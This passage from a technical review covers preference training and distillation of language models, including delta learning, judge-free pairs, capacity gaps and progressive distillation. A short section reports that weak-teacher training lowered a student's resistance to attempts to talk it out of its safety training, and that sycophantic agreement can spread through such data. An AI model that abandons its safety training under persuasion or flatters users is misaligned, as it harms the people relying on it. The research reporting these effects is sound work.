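|---|---|---|---|
| ALMoST | Size and prompt, then two filters | No judge fees | LLaMA 30B, which writes answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Version | None | GPT-4, which writes answers |
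| ZEBRA | Average benchmark score | None if scores are public | GPT-4, among the models that write answers |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores | $16,128 | GPT-4, which writes and judges |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o's scores | About $10,000 | GPT-4o, which judges |

Estimates of what judges cost vary widely. Jung and colleagues put UltraFeedback at 25 cents per prompt, while Geng and colleagues' figure for Tülu 3 comes to less than 4 cents. Xu and colleagues estimated $150,000 for GPT-4 to label the 5 million examples behind Orca, or 3 cents each. The cost depends on the judge's price and the length and number of answers per prompt, but it always grows with the number of pairs, whereas a benchmark score is a one-off cost. Jung and colleagues estimate that running a 7B model through all six tests costs about $20, most of it for GPT-4 to grade one of them. Neither kind of estimate includes the cost of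 writing the answers, which both approaches need.

The rules produce less noisy labels than their crudeness suggests. ZEBRA's labels matched people's choices roughly four times in five, about as often as Geng and colleagues' size-based labels matched GPT-4o's. Jung and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 75% in two earlier human-labelled datasets, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the pairs may differ in how hard they are to judge. Judges also make mistakes, and Pang and colleagues warn that inaccurate scores could distort their measure of difficulty.

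A judge can reject the larger model's answer when it refuses a simple question or gives the wrong number, while a rule that prefers the larger model marks that answer as chosen every time. The rule can also favour long answers, as judges do, if the larger model writes more, and ALMoST's length filter strengthens that bias. A judge's scores also show how far apart two answers are, so a developer can sort the pairs by that gap or treat the close ones separately, whereas a family ranking gives only the average gap between two models.

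Ranking answers by rule removes the need for a strong judge, but a developer may still need a strong model to write the answers. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers in Xu and colleagues' best pairs, so dropping the judge saved money but left the student dependent on GPT-4. Neither ALMoST nor Geng and colleagues' pairs of answers from 3B and 1.5B models needed a commercial model. For ALMoST, this independence had a drawback, since people preferred Vicuna, which had simply imitated ChatGPT, twice as often as they preferred ALMoST.

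## Why two weak answers can improve a stronger model

Unlike ALMoST, the student that Geng and colleagues trained did not perform worse for lack of a commercial model. It performed as well as a student trained on Tülu 3's original data. Their explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if imitating the better one would not improve the student.

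To state this exactly, let μ(x, y) measure how good the answer y is for the prompt x. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r), for which two things are true at once:

- The chosen answer y_c is no better than what the student already writes, so imitating it makes the student worse or at best changes nothing.
- Preference training on the pair raises the student above the quality of y_c.

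This claims only that such pairs exist. Many pairs with a quality gap could still be useless, and some are.

### Three small tests

In the first test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer from models that Arena rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, which left Vicuna 33B as the strongest source. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen answer in each remaining pair lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, imitation lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

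The second test replaced quality with the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for them.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
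| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The student used fewer headings after it was trained to imitate answers with three headings, but far more after DPO trained it to prefer those answers to answers with two. After DPO, it turned almost every word into a heading. The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so it doesn't train the student to stop at three. The student learned to add headings, which improves its answers only if more headings are always better.

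For the third test, Llama 3.1 8B and its 3B sibling each answered 50,000 prompts. DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already produce. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average by 1.2 points, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it by 0.7. The gain is small, but the drop when the preference was reversed suggests that it mattered which model's answers were labeled as better.

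Delta learning resembles weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2023. They trained a strong base model on labels from one weaker model, hoping it would draw on its own knowledge and outperform its teacher. Delta learning uses two teachers and trains the student on the contrast between their answers. The student has usually been through post-training already, and it has to beat its own earlier score as well as the teachers' scores. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues as a close forerunner, in which both answers in a pair were wrong but one was closer to the truth.

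### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced all the answers with pairs, one answer from Qwen2.5 3B and one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o rated the new chosen answers 3.98 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's original chosen answers.

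The table gives five of the eleven benchmarks and the average of all eleven. PopQA consists of questions about obscure facts, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for response length.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (rejected) | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (chosen) | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 57.5 |
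| Student before | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 29.6 | 57.2 |
| Student after 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 63.4 |
| Student after Tülu 3's own data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 30.3 | 63.0 |

The two recipes are best treated as tied. Both teams kept the best run from several random seeds, which can easily move an average by a few tenths of a point.

The chosen model matched the student on average, but the gap between them varied widely across benchmarks. Qwen2.5 3B scored twice as high as the student on MATH, so the gain there may be ordinary learning from a stronger teacher. IFEval and PopQA are better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student outscored both teachers and still improved. A run with Llama 3.2 models is also better evidence, because answers from a 3B model that scored 75.7 on GSM8K raised the student's score from 76.0 to 81.5. About a third of the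 overall gain came from AlpacaEval 2.

Other model pairs also worked. Preferring Llama 3.2 3B's answers to those of the 1B model raised the student's average to 61.1. Preferring Qwen2.5 1.5B's answers to those of the 0.5B model raised it to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model scored 11 points below the student. A different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, improved from 50.0 to 55.0 with the 3B and 1.5B answers. Its developers' own preference data gave 54.8. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 62.4 with Tülu.

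Geng and colleagues also trained a student on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs, which matched the cruder size-based labels 80.5% of the time. This student averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. The size rule wasn't wrong in every disagreement, since earlier work found that GPT-4 agreed with people around 65% of the time. GPT-4o's labels gave a better score on TruthfulQA, 62.4 against 57.7, but a worse one on AlpacaEval 2, probably because they taught the student to write longer answers, which that test penalises.

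### How large the gap has to be

The seven sizes of Qwen2.5 make 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. To measure the quality gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from every size on a 5-point scale. The models trained on these datasets improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, and then the gains levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same trend. Its gap and that of the 3B-over-1.5B data are both past that point, which helps explain why the higher quality of Tülu 3's chosen answers brought no benefit.

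Training on pairs that favored Qwen2.5 1.5B's answers over Qwen2.5 0.5B's worked less well than the gap between the two models predicted. The paper conjectures that the chosen answers can be somewhat weak but not much weaker than the student's, since the 1.5B model was the only chosen model far below the student.

Two pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before. Predicted loss hardly differs between sizes at that end of the family, so the gaps within these pairs should be small. But a small gap mostly means that the labels are close to random, and random labels should leave the student roughly where it was. Geng and colleagues noticed that the student's probabilities for both answers fell during these runs. They conjecture that when both answers are much better than the student's own, lowering their probabilities trains the student away from good behaviour. This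 doesn't explain why 32B over 14B, also a pair of strong models, didn't make the student worse.

Imitation helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger the teacher was. But imitating the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. Imitation was at a slight disadvantage in this comparison, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned by imitating GPT-4o and human writers and may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

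### A proof for simple classifiers

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is just a list of d weights, θ. Given an input x, a list of d random numbers, the model multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. One list of weights, θ*, always gives the right answer. Only the direction of a model's weights affects its answers, so its accuracy depends on the angle between θ and θ*:

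$$\text{accuracy}(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

A model with α = 1 is always right, one with α = 0 is guessing, and one with α = −1 is always wrong.

Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label each input, and the student learns to prefer the label y_c from the better teacher to the label y_r from the worse one. The loss is a stripped-down relative of DPO's, the negative of ln p(y_c | x) − ln p(y_r | x). Its gradient is very simple. If the teachers agree, the student's weights don't change. If only the chosen teacher answers 1, they move towards x, and if only the rejected teacher does, they move away from x. Averaged over all inputs, this pushes the student along the difference between the two teachers, each scaled to length 1:

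$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of v that points along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. Write e_0, e_c and e_r for the parts of the student and the two teachers (also scaled to length 1) that lie at right angles to θ*. The student improves at the start of training if

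$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term measures whether the teachers' errors line up with the student's.

A case with three weights shows how this works. Suppose only the first weight matters for the right answer.

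| Model | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights θ* | (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Student | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 79.5% |
| Chosen teacher | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 41.0% |
| Rejected teacher | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 29.5% |

Both teachers have a negative first weight, so both do worse than guessing. A student that imitated the chosen teacher alone would drift towards 41% accuracy. But the difference between the teachers is (0.32, 0.16, 0), which points mostly in the right direction. Adding this difference to the student once gives weights of (1.12, 0.16, 0.6) and an accuracy of 83.9%. Adding it five times gives (2.4, 0.8, 0.6) and 87.4%. The teachers shared most of their error in the second weight, so subtracting one from the other cancelled most of it.

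The result depends on which weights the errors are in. If the chosen teacher instead has the weights (−0.28, 0, 0.96), its accuracy is still 41.0%, but its error is now in the third weight, like the student's. The difference becomes (0.32, −0.8, 0.96), κ falls from 0.12 to −0.35, and adding the difference once cuts the student's accuracy to 68.1%.

Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the teachers' errors point in random directions. When a model has thousands of weights, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the second term of κ is close to zero. With a student at 80% accuracy, teachers at 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of teacher pairs will improve the student.

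The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors in that example are exactly at right angles, the formulas give a best possible accuracy of 80.2%, up from 80%. Training for much too long lowers the student's accuracy towards 57%, below both teachers, because the teachers' errors keep accumulating. The theorem therefore explains why the contrast can point in the right direction and why stopping early helps, but it does not explain a gain of six points on language benchmarks.

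### Where the assumptions may fail

Real language models make many of the same mistakes, rather than random ones, because they learn from much the same web pages. Models from one family also share a training recipe. By the formula for κ, an error that both teachers make equally often cancels and does no harm. The harmful errors are those that the chosen teacher makes more often than the rejected one and that the student also makes. Popular misconceptions could be errors of this kind, since early tests found that larger models repeated them more often.

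Shared errors can also help. In the experiment where Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to its 3B sibling's, the chosen teacher and the student were the same model. In the simple classifier, pushing a student towards itself lengthens its weight vector without changing its direction, so only the push away from the sibling has any effect. The student in the example scores 79.5%. A sibling with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 70.5% and makes the same error as the student, but larger. Subtracting the sibling's weights from the student's and adding the difference to the student once raises its score to 87.9%. A sibling with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) also scores 70.5%, but its error is unrelated to the student's, and the same step lowers the student to 69.3%. If the analogy holds, the gain of 0.4 points came from the two Llamas' errors being related, which is the opposite of what the theorem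 assumes.

The proof also assumes that the chosen teacher is better at the task, but a larger model isn't better at everything. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, Qwen2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to talk it out of its safety training, while the smaller 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. After training on their answers, the student's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The prompts probably caused part of this drop, because training on Tülu 3's original data also lowered resistance, to 79.1%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that excessive agreement with users can spread through Qwen3 pairs in a similar way.

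### Adoption in reasoning models

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's team work, used the method in its next family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data for a model that reasons at length before answering. A judge-based pipeline needs answers from many different models, and few open models published their reasoning at the time. The developers therefore took all chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and all rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, for a pool of 200,000 prompts. They removed unsuitable chosen answers but left the rejected ones unfiltered, because they expected a bad rejected answer to provide a useful contrast.

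The table shows a 7B development model before and after training. AIME is a US mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Student before | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Student after imitating Qwen3 32B | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
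| Student after DPO | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

Imitating the chosen answers lowered the score on every benchmark. DPO with the same answers raised the average by 2.6 points, mostly through maths, code and logic, though instruction following got worse. The developers suspect that imitation failed because the student had already learned from better reasoning than Qwen3 32B's. The gain from DPO persisted after later training. In a single run of each, the model scored 71.9 after reinforcement learning without the DPO stage and 74.1 with it.

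This result supports only half of the hypothesis. Training on the contrast between two answers worked where imitation failed, but the model that supplied the preferred answers scored 13 points above the student, so the two answers were not both weak.

For the Olmo 3 model that answers without long reasoning, the developers again paired answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. They added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, after making sure the rejected answers were poor enough. The two kinds of pair improved different skills, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The larger model wrote longer answers, so in the chat data the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. *Olmo 3* cites ALMoST and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, as earlier work on preference training with answers from models of different reasoning ability.

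### What the student learns from a pair

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguished two meanings of "quality gap": the gap in ability between the two models, and the gap in quality between the two answers in a single pair. To measure the second, they had a judge model rate each answer's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last.

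The student was Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and the problems came from mathematics. One dataset paired s1-7B's answers with those of its smaller sibling s1-3B, without checking which were correct. The other used answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with a correct answer chosen and an incorrect one rejected. DPO improved the student by similar amounts on both datasets. Training the student to imitate s1-7B made it worse, while training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1 made it better. This experiment comes closer to testing weak answers than the Olmo 3 experiment, and its results support the hypothesis.

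Lee and colleagues next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and took the chosen answers from stronger models, up to Nemotron 49B. As they did so, the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores kept rising. The maths results fit the levelling-off that Geng's team saw, while the science and programming results suggest that the point where gains stop depends on the task.

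A further experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Nemotron 4B answered 3,500 problems several times, and the team built pairs from every combination of right and wrong answers. The student started at 71.1% on maths and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases. Preferring a right answer to a wrong one worked best, but the reverse also helped, as did pairs in which both answers were right. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. They may be right, but it's not obvious why a wrong answer should contain better reasoning than a right one from the same model. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO on this kind of text, whichever answer is labelled "chosen". Reversing the labels did harm in Geng's experiments, so the effect may be specific to models that reason at length.

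The rated qualities were still useful for choosing pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in these ratings matched or beat training on all 16,500, and a large gap in step coherence was the most reliable selection criterion.

### Clues to which model wrote the answer

The main challenge to the hypothesis comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They put a number on the risk that Xu and colleagues ran into with their reward model, which seems to have learned to recognise the writer instead of the better answer. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who looked only at that feature would pick out the chosen answer with a probability of

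$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make bold text less predictive. The student can then lower the DPO loss by copying the larger model's formatting, much as Llama learned to produce headings. With a pool of models and a judge, answers from the model that uses bold text more often are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bold text predicts the choice less reliably.

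To test this in practice, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs in which Qwen3 4B's answer was preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. The table shows the change in each student's average score across seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Student | Many models, with judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
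|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Every student did better with the judged data. Other pairs of teachers gave similar results. For OLMo 2 1B, five pairs changed the average on four benchmarks by −0.14 points between them, compared with +4.80 for the original data. One of these pairs, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, which was used for Olmo 3, gained 0.67 points.

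The evidence that style clues caused the shortfall is less direct. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only 11 formatting features, excluding length, scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected answers for one pair of teachers and 100% for another, where 50% is guessing. Students trained on a single pair of teachers also learned to rank their training pairs more accurately than students trained on the judged data, but did no better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were exploiting shortcuts. But answers from a 4B and a 0.6B model may also differ more in quality than two answers from a mixed pool, which would make them easier to rank even without shortcuts.

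A further test used answers from nine models, labelled by the models' benchmark scores without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B, but it did not rise for Mistral 7B. Mixing the teachers therefore recovered some of the lost improvement, but it also changed the quality of the answers, so variety may not explain the whole increase.

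These results conflict with Geng's, where OLMo 2 7B gained 5.0 points from a single pair of teachers and did as well as with judged data. One difference is length. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of pairs, which made length an easy clue for students. In Geng's data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, partly because Qwen2.5 1.5B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of OLMo 2 teachers wrote answers of similar length and nearly all their students still did worse than with the judged data, though often better than students trained on the Qwen3 pairs. Curci and colleagues did not try Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, the best pair in Geng's main experiment, and their OLMo student had 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so either the teachers or the student could account for the difference.

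## Choosing teachers and rejected answers

Most of the experiments on delta learning changed the chosen and the rejected answer together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Other researchers have varied one at a time. In some experiments, cheaper alternatives worked better than the usual methods of getting chosen answers from the strongest model available and rejected answers from the student's own mistakes.

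### When a stronger teacher makes a weaker student

The capacity gap is the finding that, past some point, a stronger teacher produces a weaker student. The usual explanation is that a small student can't reproduce everything in a very capable model's answers, so it learns less from them than from a simpler teacher's. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, note that teacher and student can also differ in reasoning style, such as how long their solutions are. They accept that the gap exists but think it is still unclear how much it matters in realistic use.

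In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained base models (the students) to imitate each set of answers. The main students had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the average of three win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Teacher family | Teacher sizes | Student's score with each |
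|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 13.7, 21.6, 21.1, 20.1, 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 14.3, 17.9, 16.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 17.5, 24.0, 25.0 |

Several larger teachers did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which the team calls the Larger Models' Paradox. Some of these differences could be chance. When the team redrew the training prompts four times for a 4B student, the student's score had a standard deviation of about 3%, and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen teachers are within 7% of one another. The capacity gap also doesn't explain the Qwen results well. It should hurt most with the largest teacher, but the 72B model was by far the best Qwen teacher for this student, and it was a better teacher than the 32B model for all five smaller students.

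With another set of instructions, the 4B student scored 16.2 after imitating Qwen2.5 72B and 5.7 after imitating GPT-4. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short to score well with the AI judges. A teacher can do well on these two tests because the judges favor its style, even if a student doesn't learn more from its answers.

To predict which teacher will work best without training on all of them, the team divides the quality of a teacher's answers by a penalty for how strange the student finds them:

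$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here r is the average score from a reward model, L is the untrained student's average loss on the answers, and β is set to 3. A teacher with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0 scores 3, while one with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 scores 4. The predicted ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the actual ranking. The reward model without the penalty reached 0.87, so accounting for how familiar the answers were to the student added little.

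In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a clearer pattern that depends on the student's size. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition maths problems and averaged their scores on five maths tests. The first comparison was between Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 3B as teachers. The second was between long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that reviews its own steps, and short ones from Qwen2.5 32B. Each figure below is the student's score with the first teacher minus its score with the second.

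| Qwen2.5 student | 72B teacher minus 3B teacher | Long solutions minus short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| 3B | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| 7B | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| 14B | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| 32B | +6.5 | +13.7 |

Four Llama students followed the same pattern: the 1B model learned better from the small teacher, and the 3B, 8B and 70B models learned better from the large one. Two of the five tests have only 40 and 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by 0.5 or 0.7 points, and the results for the 1.5B and 3B students in the first column are effectively ties. A large teacher therefore clearly hurt only the smallest students, while long reasoning hurt every Qwen student up to 3B. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that an 8B student gained more from imitating stronger teachers.

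Model size may partly be a proxy for knowledge of the subject. A 1.5B Qwen model specialised in maths had much less trouble with long solutions than the general 1.5B model. Mixing solutions from two teachers also helped. The 3B student scored 45.8 when one fifth of its training solutions came from the 72B teacher and the rest from the 3B teacher, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when they all came from one teacher.

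### A scaling law for distillation

Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation. In the two studies above, the students saw only the text that the teachers wrote. In the original form of distillation, the student also sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token and learns to match all of them, which carries far more information per token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, used this form at Apple to measure how the student's loss depends on the teacher's. Their teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The fitted law is

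$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

- L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's.
- The last bracket is a Chinchilla-style penalty for the student's limited size, N_S, and limited number of training tokens, D_S.
- L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens.
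- The two factors before the last bracket make the penalty larger as the teacher's loss falls. The constant d₁ sets the point, relative to L̃_S, where the rate of growth changes, and c₀, c₁ and f₁ set how fast it grows.

A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. In an invented example, if three teachers had losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, and the second term were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the student's loss would be 2.6, 2.5 and 2.6, so the middle teacher would be best. The law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including those of students stronger than the ones used to fit it.

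The teacher's size and training data affect the formula only through its loss. Busbridge and colleagues checked this by training teachers of many sizes at fixed compute, and found that teachers with equal loss produced equally good students. An overtrained small model can therefore be as good a teacher as a larger model with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run. When the compute budget has to cover training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, and extra compute is better used to train the teacher for longer.

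Where the gap begins depends on how well the student can learn compared with the teacher. That ability depends on how much text the student trains on as well as its size, so a student given more tokens can make use of a better teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also proved that a capacity gap can arise in a much simpler setting, where a model is a weighted sum of fixed patterns and the sum of the squared weights is capped. Suppose the truth has two patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the cap is 1. A teacher that can represent only the first pattern gives it a weight of 1. A better teacher represents both, but has to shrink each weight to 0.71 to stay under the cap. A student that can represent only the first pattern learns a weight of 1 from the weaker teacher and 0.71 from the better one, so it ends up further from the truth with the better teacher. Language models have no such explicit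 cap, so the proof shows one way a gap can arise but doesn't establish that this is the cause in practice.

In the same experiments, ordinary pretraining always matched or overtook distillation when given enough text or compute. Distillation was more efficient only below a threshold of text or compute that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. For a developer who wants one model and has no teacher, training the model directly is more efficient. Most post-training data is text written by a teacher model. Busbridge and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to students that see only such text, but they didn't test this.

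### More answers from a cheaper model

Comparisons between teachers usually give each of them the same number of answers, although a large model costs more per answer. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, gave each teacher the same compute instead. Compute per token is proportional to a model's parameter count, P, so if solutions are equally long, the number of samples per question, S, from the weak and cheap model (WC) and the strong and expensive one (SE) should satisfy

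$$S_{\text{WC}} = \frac{P_{\text{SE}}}{P_{\text{WC}}}\, S_{\text{SE}}$$

Gemma 2 9B can therefore write three solutions for each one from Gemma 2 27B. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds 50% of the time for the 27B model and 30% of the time for the 9B model, at least one of three attempts by the 9B model succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

The team sampled solutions to the MATH problems and kept those with the correct final answer. At the smaller of two budgets, the 9B model solved 11% more of the problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. But 7% more of its solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, according to human ratings of only 50 solutions per model.

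Students still did better when trained on the 9B model's solutions than on the 27B model's. Gemma 7B's relative gain was about 6% on MATH, and on the easier GSM8K problems it was 4.2% at the small budget and 1.3% at the large one. Even the 27B model improved more from the 9B model's solutions than from its own. In a second set of experiments, the team matched Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro by price instead of compute, and Flash's data gave better results.

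This result is about compute, and is weak evidence of which model writes the better answer. It also depends on having known answers to check the solutions against. Without them, the developer would also keep the wrong solutions, and the 9B model writes more of those.

### Teachers of rising strength

If a student can learn from stronger teachers as it improves, it makes sense to change teachers during training, a method called progressive distillation. One version uses copies of a single teacher saved at successive points in the teacher's training. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, found that a student learned faster this way on an artificial problem, because the unfinished copies contained a hint about what to learn first that was missing from the finished teacher.

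Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, match the teacher to the difficulty of the problem. They sort the problems from easy to hard, by the number of steps in a worked solution or by the student's loss. They drop any teacher that does badly on the task, split the sorted list evenly among the rest, and give the easiest part to the weakest teacher and the hardest to the strongest.

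The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 students, averaged over three runs. The 0.5B student learned grade-school maths (GSM8K) from 3B and 7B teachers, and the 3B student learned MATH from 7B and 14B teachers.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B student | MATH, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller teacher only | 44.9% | 55.0% |
| Larger teacher only | 44.6% | 54.6% |
| Both teachers in turn, problems unsorted | 46.0% | 55.0% |
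| Both in turn, problems from easy to hard | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| Same, with the order of teachers reversed | 45.1% | 55.2% |
| Same, with the order of problems reversed | 45.5% | 54.9% |

The larger teacher was more accurate than the smaller one on both tests but made no difference to the student. Sorting the problems without changing the teacher added at most about a point on either test, consistent with Mordig and colleagues' finding that easy-to-hard order alone doesn't reliably help imitation. Making both changes raised the student's score by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH compared with the smaller teacher alone, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The student's score rose by more than 3 points on two sets of commonsense and science questions.

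The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. Cao and colleagues argue that the best teacher depends on the difficulty of the problem, because a strong teacher is harder to imitate on easy problems and more often right on hard ones. In their test, the 7B teacher beat the 3B teacher by 0.4 points on the hardest fifth of the problems and lost to it by 0.8 on the easiest fifth. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The sequence may instead help for some other reason, for example because the student trains last on hard problems with mostly correct solutions.

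### Smaller models as a source of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues discarded incorrect solutions, but preference training needs them as rejected answers. The student's own mistakes seem the natural choice, since it has to stop making them. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested this idea by changing only the source of the rejected answers.

The students were Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Each student first learned to imitate about 76,000 GPT-4o programs that had passed their tests, then trained with DPO on about 24,000 new programming tasks. The chosen answer for each new task was also a verified GPT-4o program. Every rejected program had failed at least one test, so all the labels were correct according to the tests. The rejected programs came from a smaller Qwen2.5 model, from the original version of the student, or from the student after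 the imitation stage.

The table shows the share of programs that passed, with four programs sampled for each of 5,000 new problems.

| Student | After imitation | More imitation, no DPO | DPO, original model's errors | DPO, trained student's errors | DPO, smaller models' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
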